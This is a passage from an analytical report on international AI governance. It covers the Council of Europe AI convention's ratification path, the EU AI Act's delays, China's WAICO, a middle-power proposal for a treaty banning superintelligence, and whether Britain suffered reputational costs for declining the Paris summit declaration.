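One duty does extend to laboratories. Members must, as appropriate, exchange information about AI developments that could seriously affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research or in private companies. The research exclusion explicitly leaves this duty in place. If a member learned that a laboratory on its territory had lost control of a model, it would therefore have a legal basis for warning the others, although it could still decide that a warning was not appropriate. The incident channel between the United States and China is meant for faster warnings, but so far it rests on published understandings and binds neither government.

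Outside supervision would be light. Member governments would meet in a Conference of the Parties, which could recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably. Each state would report on its work within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would need at least one independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The conference could not fine a state or order it to change its law, and no court has jurisdiction over disputes under the convention. A government could leave by giving notice, which would take effect three to four months later.

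### Who has signed, and when the convention could take effect

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, as of 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
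| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation | European Union |

The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten that signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. Uruguay became the first Latin American signatory that September, and Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026.

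The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. If Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay all ratified, the total would reach five, but the convention would still not take effect. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, or another Council member signs, the three must come from the 15 members in the table.

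Once three months have passed since the last necessary ratification, the convention takes effect on the first day of the next month.

| Last necessary ratification | Three months end | Convention takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | 15 April 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| 28 February 2027 | 28 May 2027 | 1 June 2027, three weeks before the Geneva summit |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 1 July 2027, after the Geneva summit |
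| 31 July 2027 | 31 October 2027 | 1 November 2027, four weeks before the G20 meets in Manchester |

Two years is not unusually long for ratification, which can require a parliamentary vote, negotiations between ministries and a check of existing law. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports a second explanation from Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer. Once the treaty takes effect, the Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor its members, and common expectations could become stricter over time. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is formally a treaty but for now works mostly as a signal. His explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether the cause is a slow parliament or a reluctant government.

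The delay also keeps other countries out. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate the convention can sign it. Other countries, such as Kenya and India, must wait until it is in force and then be invited with the unanimous consent of the parties. The drafters described the framework as "globally applicable", but it can expand beyond the countries that negotiated it only after enough of them ratify it.

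The United States signed the convention under the Biden administration but is unlikely to ratify it. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to send the treaty to the Senate, and ratification normally requires the consent of two-thirds of that body.

### How the EU uses law to gain influence

The EU's strongest asset in AI diplomacy is its market, because foreign companies must follow its rules to sell there. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and sets duties for others. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives the EU a way to spread this approach to countries where the Act does not apply. Eunews reported that on the day the convention was signed, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the Act "goes global".

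Ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention required little of the EU. In early 2026, two European Parliament committees recommended joining and considered the convention compatible with the AI Act (Szczepanski, 2026, *Council of Europe AI Convention*). The full Parliament then approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, 2026, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified on 15 May, at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Moldova. In its declaration on companies, it said it would meet the convention's obligations through the AI Act, supported by other EU law.

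The negotiators also accepted a clause that lets EU countries apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers, provided they respect its purpose and apply it fully in their dealings with other members. The clause shows that the other governments were willing to adapt the treaty to the EU's legal system. The list of signatories is more ambiguous evidence of how much the EU's approach appeals to other governments. Of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, seven are candidates for EU membership and three more, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, already follow most of the EU's market rules. These ten have reasons to align with EU law that have little to do with AI. The signatures of Britain, Japan and Canada are better evidence that the approach appeals to governments with a free choice, but none of the three has ratified the convention.

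Ten weeks after ratifying, the EU postponed part of the law on which it had based its commitment. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first group, which includes software for sorting job applicants, was originally due to comply from August 2026. The high-risk rules cover risk management, documentation and human oversight, and are the part of the Act closest to the convention's requirements.

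The delay probably does not put the EU in breach. The convention is not yet in force, and it allows members to vary their measures with the severity and probability of harm. If it took effect on 1 June 2027, the EU would be bound six months before the first postponed duties began. During that time it could cite its data protection law and the parts of the AI Act that already apply. Its first report would be due by June 2029, after both new start dates.

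The delay has weakened the EU's diplomatic position more than its legal one. EU officials try to persuade other governments that binding rules are practical, and opponents can now answer that the EU could not apply its own on time. Supporters of the delay can reply that companies needed technical standards that were not ready, and that the rules will still be binding when they take effect. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, have applied since August 2025. A second postponement, beyond December 2027, would suggest that governments joining the convention to align with Europe are aligning with a law that keeps changing.

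### WAICO's members and functions

WAICO grew much faster than the convention. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li Qiang proposed the organisation. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among them. The other seven are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to a list from the Russian outlet 360.ru. Fudan University reported that eight more governments, including Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July. China put the total at 38 in November.

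The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems from different suppliers work together, and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that members will also align national strategies and run joint research and education projects. In his speech the day after the signing, Xi offered 5,000 AI training places over five years to people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa. China and Russia have accepted the agreement, but the organisation has not yet started work.

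No major Western democracy has signed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society Center for China Analysis, 2026) describes two ways to interpret this. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and it is content for the West to stay away. In the complementary reading, WAICO offers training and computing power that developing countries have also asked the UN for, so WAICO and the UN could combine their programmes. Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about WAICO's work. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers, because a boycott would leave AI for development to Beijing.

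UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave the organisation some legitimacy, but he also said that every nation needed a seat at the table, which is an argument for the UN as much as for WAICO.

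Signing the WAICO agreement has not stopped members from joining groups led by the United States or Europe. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, signed both the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington, a statement favouring regulation that encourages innovation (Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*). These governments seem to treat membership as one more source of help. WAICO's size is therefore good evidence that China's offer appeals to them, but weaker evidence that they would side with China against the United States.

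### Whether WAICO sets any safety duties

The founding governments describe safety as one of WAICO's aims. China's foreign ministry lists the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, and RCC the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. But these aims do not oblige members to do anything specific, and none of these accounts includes a duty to test models, report incidents, admit inspectors or hold back a dangerous system.

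Kazakhstan's preparations to join WAICO also suggest that the agreement would not require members to regulate AI developers. The AI ministry published the draft for public comment and said that joining would have no negative social, economic or legal consequences for the country, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Governments tend to play down the drawbacks of treaties they want to sign, but the ministry would have found it hard to say this about a duty to regulate developers. The draft also limits cooperation to civilian purposes, so WAICO, like the Council of Europe's convention, leaves out military AI.

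Some supporters consider the lack of such duties reasonable. Xiong (2026) argues in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* that developing countries must acquire the means to build, use and govern AI before they worry about frontier systems they do not make. Xiong overstates the case by describing all the founders as members of the Global South, since Russia, Belarus and Serbia are among them. China itself is a frontier developer, and a rule on testing would affect its companies far more than Lesotho's.

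WAICO could still acquire a safety role through technical standards. If its members agreed on a common test for whether a model helps people make weapons, a health or interior ministry could require it before buying a system. Graylin's conversations in Shanghai suggest how China might use such a role. People close to Chinese regulators told him that "safety" mostly meant security and control of information, including whether AI output followed the state's content rules. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress there, although Xi mentioned that risk in his speech. He sees more hope for joint work against the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

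### The proposal for a treaty against superintelligence

Neither treaty would prevent a company from building superintelligence. Some campaigners therefore want a binding agreement that bans anyone from building it. One detailed plan would have middle powers begin such an agreement without the United States or China. Its advocates argue for it in six steps.

1. Superintelligence could lead to human extinction, or give whoever controls it permanent dominance over everyone else.
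2. The race may have a single winner. A country that automated AI research could improve its systems faster than its rivals, so its lead would keep growing. Nuclear powers deter one another because each can retaliate, but the losers of this race might have no way to do so.
3. Middle powers cannot win the race, and none of them alone can make the superpowers stop. A country that sides with a superpower has to trust that its patron will respect its independence after winning. It also has little protection if its patron loses control of the technology.
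4. Most middle powers therefore share an interest in preventing anyone from building superintelligence, including their allies.
5. Together they have enough economic weight to impose a price. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in its research, all members would respond together, with penalties rising from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.
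6. As the group grew, staying outside would cost more. Eventually one superpower would gain more by joining and isolating its rival than by racing, and the other would have to follow.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to anger a superpower alone.

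The argument depends heavily on its second step. If automated research produced a runaway lead, waiting would be very dangerous. But automated research may run into the shortages of computing power and data that the AI Security Institute's directors mention. Rivals might then keep up, and governments would have more time to negotiate with the superpowers directly.

The threshold also affects who would have to join. The EU produces roughly a sixth of world output but has only about 6 per cent of the world's people. Adding Britain, Japan and Canada would meet the economic condition but fall far short of the population one. The EU and India together would just about meet both. Without India, the group would need several large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have signed the WAICO agreement. Under this plan, developing countries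 would have to give up American and Chinese AI services on joining, although they have mostly asked for more access to AI.

### Enforcing a ban without the superpowers

Members would need to know when an outsider had crossed a red line, but the research that matters most takes place inside a few American and Chinese companies. The plan is meant to work alongside a separate verification system, which could operate on the superpowers' territory only if they accepted inspectors. Until then, members would rely on intelligence, leaks and signs such as unusually large data centres. They would have to agree on what this evidence meant before risking a trade war.

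Automatic penalties would deter outsiders only if members trusted one another to impose them. Advocates want every response written down in advance so that nobody has to improvise and no member faces retaliation alone. Such a system requires far more delegation than governments have accepted. In the Council of Europe's convention, states would not let a court settle disputes over AI in welfare offices and courtrooms, yet under this plan an agreed procedure could commit them to an embargo on the United States.

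The claim to self-defence is the weakest part legally. The UN Charter recognises the right if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree to treat it as one, but their treaty would not bind states that have not joined. Using force against either superpower would also mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

The advocates cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for restricting trade. Washington and Moscow supported both from the start. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer match, because states without nuclear weapons wrote it over the objections of states that had them. It took effect in January 2021, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. It also lacks the trade penalties that the AI plan would add, so its record is not evidence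 that such penalties would fail.

Those penalties could hurt the superpowers, which could not quickly replace Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers of memory chips and chipmaking equipment. But the weakness in Forethought's plan applies here too, since each of these countries relies on American protection and might accept a private offer from Washington. The advocates concede that economic pressure may stop working once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach. It may then accept enormous temporary losses to get there, and even complete isolation might not stop it.

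*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as an incentive for states to join. An international agency would check that countries regulate frontier developers properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a second agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that the chip trade would be easier to control than the nuclear trade, because one to three companies dominate many steps in the chip supply chain, while each sensitive nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers.

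This design depends on two conditions. First, AI progress must continue to require huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield accepts that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers found a way around that. Second, the United States must lead the effort, which seemed more likely in 2024. It already controls chip exports to keep its advantage over China, and it would have to give part of that power to an agency it now says is unnecessary.

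Chinese opinion may be more open to a narrower agreement. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai raised, without prompting, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A shared testing standard would give the two governments common results to compare before either had to trust the other to keep a treaty, though it would not ban anything.

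## What it costs a country to decline

No government has to accept a summit declaration or treaty on AI, and several have turned one down. Commentators often warn that refusing damages a country's reputation. That warning depends on four claims.

1. Other governments expected the country to sign.
2. They noticed that it had not.
3. They drew a conclusion about the country, for instance that it had become a less dependable partner on AI.
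4. They then treated it differently, perhaps by consulting it less or leaving it out of a drafting group.

Refusing to sign costs a country in its dealings with others only if they expected a signature, noticed its absence and treated the country differently as a result. News reports usually settle the first two points, but changes in treatment take months to appear and have many possible causes. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, warned that nobody can disprove a theory of reputation that offers no way to assess the loss, because any outcome will fit it. A fair test therefore has to specify beforehand what would count as evidence of a cost. In AI diplomacy, a real cost should appear as fewer invitations, lost drafting roles, departing partners or proposals that other governments ignore.

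### Refusing to sign and breaking a promise

The best-known account of reputation in international law concerns promises a state has already made. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman asks why governments obey rules that nobody can force them to obey. Thompson summarises his three answers: if a government breaks the rules, other states may stop cooperating in return, they may punish it, and it needs to look trustworthy to find future partners. Guzman gives most weight to the third, because a government known for keeping its word can make promises that others believe.

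Guzman defines a state's reputation as judgments about how it responded to past legal obligations, which others use to predict whether it will comply in future. A government that declines to sign takes on no obligation that it could break. By this definition, Britain's refusal to sign in Paris did not affect its reputation.

Brewster points to a different kind of reputation, that of a "good global citizen". A state that keeps every promise can still look like a poor citizen if it stays out of agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a reply to Guzman on the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes a similar point about the court, which tries war crimes. It argues that most states improve their reputation by joining while giving up little or nothing, and that the United States loses some merely by refusing.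 This argument describes how refusal could hurt a country but does not measure the harm.

Scholars often use "reputation" to mean both a country's standing as an honourable member of the international community and its record of keeping commitments. Downs and Jones (2002) noted in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that nobody had produced a theory of how the two are connected. The difference matters for diplomatic texts on AI, because a government that signs only what it intends to carry out can protect its record but may look less cooperative than one that signs everything and does little.

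### How far the damage spreads

Guzman compares the effect of a broken promise to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further away. Downs and Jones expect the damage to spread much less. They imagine a family that hires a teenager to build a website and finds that the teenager can barely program. If the family has only just met the teenager, it may also cancel a plan to have the teenager look after the house and pets. If the teenager has worked reliably for the family for years, it will only avoid asking for more programming.

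Other governments have long records of how most states behave, so Downs and Jones argue that states have several reputations, one for each kind of agreement. When a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to trust it less only on agreements that become harder to keep for similar reasons and that matter no more to it than the one it broke. Britain broke no agreement in Paris, but the same reasoning applies. A government's refusal to sign a text about access to AI and sustainability gives Japan very little evidence about whether that government's testers will share a method for measuring biological-weapons risk.

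A refusal can even lead other governments to expect more cooperation from a country on another subject. Brewster gives the example of a Green party that wins an election. Other governments might expect it to keep environmental treaties more faithfully but to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Similarly, a country that rejects a text for neglecting national security might look like a better partner on security.

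Downs and Jones also distinguish reputation from punishment. A government that has lost confidence in a partner cuts back cooperation where the partner's next failure would do the government the most harm, while one that wants to punish cuts back where that would hurt the partner most. Trump's decision not to invite South Africa to the Miami G20 summit looks like punishment. It shows that Washington was angry about the Johannesburg declaration, but not that other governments thought less of South Africa.

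The best historical evidence that reputations affect what states can obtain comes from lending. *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* (Tomz 2007) uses archives in nine countries to study government borrowing over three centuries. Investors changed their view of a borrower when it did something they did not expect, and concern for reputation sustained both lending and repayment. Tomz found little evidence that creditors threatened defaulters with force or trade sanctions, or conspired to cut off their loans.

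Reputation is easier to study in lending than in diplomacy, because interest rates and loan terms reflect what investors think of a borrower, and a missed payment is a clear breach. There is no comparable measure of how much other countries trust a government's word on AI. Still, if reputations change when a country does something unexpected, then refusing to sign in Paris should have hurt Britain, which had started the summit series, more than the United States, whose new president had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. China should have gained something, because its signature surprised some observers.

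### The two refusals in Paris

The Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025. Modi, its co-host, called for collective efforts to set standards and address risks, and JD Vance spoke after him. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States the preferred partner of other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would use AI to create jobs.

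Vance was open to some international rules. He said the United States did not want to go it alone, and that trust required international regulation that fostered AI instead of strangling it. But he said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. He criticized two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy, saying their compliance costs fell heavily on smaller firms.

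Vance also warned against buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian governments, which Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took to mean China. He then left the hall. Ursula von der Leyen spoke next, and Macron argued in his closing address that people would reject AI without rules they could trust. China signed the statement that day, but the United States did not.

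*Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the precise American reasons for declining to sign the statement were unclear. CSIS reported that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, objections that fit the speech.

Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesman said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance", and thought the text avoided harder questions about national security. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and said it had based the decision on Britain's own interest.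 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to see what in the text the government could disagree with.

Critics focused on credibility. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said in its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. Pinsent Masons saw the same danger, mainly because ministers had not clearly explained their decision, although it thought the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a change of policy. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the decision because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners.

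A government that had built its AI diplomacy on severe risk could have declined to sign on safety grounds, because the statement named no severe risk from frontier AI. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign it.

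Britain's later conduct weakens that explanation. A year after refusing to sign in Paris, the same prime minister's government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has the same faults. It deals with security in a vague sentence and adds no clarity about global governance.

The rival explanation is that Britain followed the United States. The two governments made the same choice at all four AI summits, signing three times and declining once. But Britain did not copy every American refusal. On 5 February 2026 it endorsed a text on military AI that the United States declined to endorse, and a week later it voted for the UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against.

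Britain had reason for caution in February 2025. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the British government hoped to benefit from his new trade policy. A wish to avoid an early quarrel with him would explain why Britain declined the Paris text, then signed a similarly vague one once the United States was willing to sign too. Officials may also have disliked the Paris text itself. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the internal advice.

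### Whether Britain paid for it

People clearly expected Britain to sign the declaration, since it had hosted the Bletchley summit, co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the texts from both. CSIS found that the two countries that declined, Britain and the United States, dominated news coverage of the declaration, though Vance's speech probably drew much of that attention to Washington.

Other governments' conclusions are much harder to establish. The warnings about credibility came from British campaigners, researchers and lawyers, but a country's standing depends on what foreign governments think. Full Fact also had a special interest in the statement, because it works on misinformation and the signatories had promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Five months after Paris, Ritchie and colleagues still described Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety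 efforts. As AI governance researchers they know the subject well, but they do not speak for any foreign ministry.

Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which may have affected opinion as much as the refusal did. A foreign official who concluded that Britain had lost interest in some safety questions could have been reacting to either event.

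The way other governments treated Britain afterwards gives better evidence, and most of it points against a cost.

- **New Delhi, February 2026.** India accepted Britain's signature, but it was collecting as many as it could, so this tells us little.
- **The testing network, December 2025.** Britain became coordinator of the international network of testing institutes ten months after Paris. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea all belong to the network and had all signed the Paris statement. France had most cause for resentment as the host.
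- **The International AI Safety Report, February 2026.** Britain kept its central role in the second edition, and China, which had signed in Paris, still nominated an expert.
- **The Manchester Compact, November 2026.** Burnham's proposal would face the same obstacles in Washington, Beijing and London if Britain had signed in Paris. It is also less than a week old, so few governments have had time to respond.

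The network is the most informative of these cases because its members had to trust Britain with continuing work. It does not show that the refusal was harmless, though, because several other factors could explain the result.

If Britain lost a little trust by refusing to sign the Paris statement, any of several things could have hidden the loss. Britain's testers were useful enough to give its partners a reason to overlook a great deal. The United States also refused that day, which made Britain's refusal less conspicuous. The statement was weak, so the people who cared most about severe risk had little reason to defend it. Britain also signed other documents in Paris, which showed that it had not walked away from the summit. Nobody can observe how much more influence Britain would have had if it had signed the statement. If a minister who used to call London began calling Ottawa after the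 summit, there would be no public record of the change.

Britain has also changed its prime minister. Brewster argues that the damage from a past decision depends on what others think caused it. A successor can repair the damage quickly if they blame a particular leader, but it lasts longer if they blame the voters or the structure of the state. Foreign governments that attributed the Paris decision to Starmer have little reason to hold it against Burnham. Those that attributed it to Britain's dependence on the United States would expect the same from any prime minister, and would be slower to accept Burnham's description of Britain as an honest broker.

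### What followed other refusals

The United States and China have declined more AI texts than Britain has, and other governments have continued to seek them out.

| Refusal | Earlier support | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China: ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Endorsed the Bletchley Declaration | France and India secured its endorsement in Paris nine months later |
| China: military AI text, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the first such text, in The Hague | Direct talks with the United States on military AI in 2026 |
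| United States: Paris statement, February 2025 | Endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under Biden | Endorsed India's text a year later |
| United States: G20 declaration, Johannesburg, November 2025 | Joined earlier G20 language on AI | Took over the G20 presidency in rotation |
| United States: International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Named as a backer of the first edition | The report appeared without its support |
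| United States and China: military AI text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Both endorsed the 2023 text; the United States also endorsed the 2024 text | Fewer endorsements from other states |

China refused to endorse two texts at separate meetings in Seoul in 2024. The first was the AI summit's statement on severe risks, and the second was a "Blueprint for Action" from REAIM, a different series of meetings on responsible military AI. Any damage to China's reputation did not stop France and India from wanting its name on their statement, or 37 other governments from signing China's own treaty in 2026. Those governments mostly wanted training, models and investment, which the Seoul texts did not affect.

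The American administration boycotted the whole G20 summit in Johannesburg, partly over its quarrel with South Africa, so other members could learn little from its absence about its views on the declaration's AI passages. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that the United States could become a "rule-taker" if others agreed on norms without it. The remaining members adopted a declaration that links AI to development, inclusion and data governance, and American negotiators lost the chance to change it.

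That loss is small so far, because the declaration is not binding and the United States has since used its own G20 presidency to press the same countries for the opposite approach. The warning would come true if countries put the Johannesburg wording into national laws or purchasing rules that American companies had to follow.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the Safety Report's second edition and then declined to back the final one, but the reason is unclear. The Commerce Department, which the first edition had named, gave no public explanation when a reporter asked. Officials may have objected to the findings, or they may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

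Bengio would have preferred American support, but his team published without it. The administration had commented on drafts, so it had some chance to influence the content without endorsing it. The administration has no nominee on the advisory panel, but other governments still use American testing guidance.

Refusal had its widest visible effect at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its "Pathways to Action" was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 had endorsed it by the close. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40, compared with more than 50 for the 2023 text and more than 60 for the 2024 one. Britain, Canada, France and Germany were among the countries that signed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration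 on military use of AI* (2026).

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, think that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. RSIS also attributes the hesitancy to a loss of momentum after organisers postponed the summit from 2025.

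Declining has fewer consequences for a country when many others also decline. When fifty of the 85 countries at a meeting decline its text, nobody singles out any but the largest. A middle power that stayed off the A Coruña list therefore probably faced no consequences.

Outsiders can also misread a refusal. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Four of them, the United States, China, Britain and France, had already said that humans should control the use of those weapons. Anyone who looked only at the vote would have wrongly concluded that they rejected this principle.

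### What a refusal costs the host

The host often loses more than the country that declines. France wanted its summit to attract investors, but much of the coverage of its declaration was about the two countries that didn't sign. CSIS reported that some European officials were considering calling for an end to the summits because the Paris one had produced so little, and wanted to focus on the UN's work instead. The summits continued, but for a time it was unclear how much the next host would gain from holding one.

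Spain had more at stake in the A Coruña text itself. In *Summit 2026*, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" that would turn agreed principles into measures. The text reflects two of the five main recommendations an expert commission had made for it. RSIS suggests the other three were dropped because nuclear-armed states want no conditions on how they use their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new permanent bodies. Spain therefore gave up some substance and still got fewer signatures than the previous hosts. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

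When countries decline to sign, hosts can limit the damage by moving the work elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea, which led the first two REAIM summits, sponsored resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024 and 2025. France presented an AI foundation and a coalition on sustainable AI alongside its statement. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that such institutions and their funding mattered far more than the communiqué.

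A host can also weaken its text in advance to avoid a refusal, which disadvantages the governments that wanted a stronger version. It can instead accept a country's absence, as South Africa did, but South Africa then faced Washington's anger.

### Signing and doing nothing

Under Guzman's theory, a government that signs a declaration and does nothing should be worse off than one that declines to sign, because it has broken its word. This rarely happens in AI diplomacy, because most declarations are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Even when the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul did not appear in the Paris statement, all the Seoul signatories shared the failure and no single government had to answer for it.

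The companies that signed the Seoul commitments faced more scrutiny than governments, because each had made its own dated promise and METR could list those that missed the deadline. Governments could face the same scrutiny if they made individual promises with dates, but they have mostly avoided doing so.

Experience with human rights treaties suggests that even clear failures need not lead to exclusion. Brewster notes that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new treaties. This is partly because organisers hope membership will improve their conduct, and partly because a long list of members looks like success.

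Refusing to sign a declaration makes news on the day of the summit, while failing to act on one happens on no particular day and gets little coverage. A government that wants to avoid criticism therefore has an incentive to sign a text it has no intention of acting on. Starmer's spokesman said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". If a government applied that rule, its partners could rely more on its signatures, because they would show what it meant to do. But Britain signed the New Delhi text, which had the same weaknesses it had criticised in Paris, so it is hard to believe that it applied the rule consistently.

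If countries that sign a declaration face no consequences for doing nothing, others learn little from their signatures or from another country's refusal to sign. A declaration with dated promises from each country would make it more embarrassing to decline, and also to sign and then fail to deliver.

### Whether great powers pay less

When members of an agreement can keep the benefits to themselves, as in a trade deal, Downs and Jones expect other states to forgive powerful states more for breaking it, because they value those relationships most. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. In agreements about public goods, Downs and Jones think the damage to a state's reputation depends on how much the agreement is worth to the state that breaks it, and hardly at all on the state's size.

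AI diplomacy involves both kinds of benefit. Washington can grant or refuse access to frontier models and advanced chips, so governments that want it have good reason to overlook a missing American signature. The decisions of India, Germany and the Netherlands fit the theory closely, since all three signed the Paris statement and joined the American-led Pax Silica in 2026.

Protection from a catastrophic AI failure is closer to a public good, but a country's size matters here because a few companies in two countries build most frontier AI. An agreement without those countries would leave out most of the danger. Brewster argues that shutting states out of a climate treaty for missing their emissions targets would harm the climate more than the original failure did, so other members tend to offer them help or easier terms. Organisers of AI talks have the same reason to keep inviting the United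 States and China. Horowitz and Kahn assume that the REAIM summits will always invite both. Tanner and colleagues describe how the United States took part in both the G7 summit and the UN's AI dialogue in the summer of 2026, after a year and a half of refusals.

Repeated refusal protects the United States as well. If reputations change when a government defies expectations, as Tomz found among borrowers, a government that everyone expects to refuse loses little by refusing again. But other countries stop relying on its support. Graylin heard such doubts in Shanghai, although missing signatures are not their most likely source. The United States has also left agreements it had joined, which is much closer to the broken promises that Guzman's theory is about. Great powers may therefore lose little by declining to join an agreement and more by leaving one.

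There is less evidence on middle powers. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in the journal World Politics, finds that recent books are moving towards agreement that reputation matters under particular conditions, which suggests that refusing could do some countries considerable harm. Britain should have been one of them, since it was prominent, lacked the power of the United States and surprised its partners. It suffered no clear loss, but its usefulness as a tester protected it, and a country without that advantage might have fared worse.

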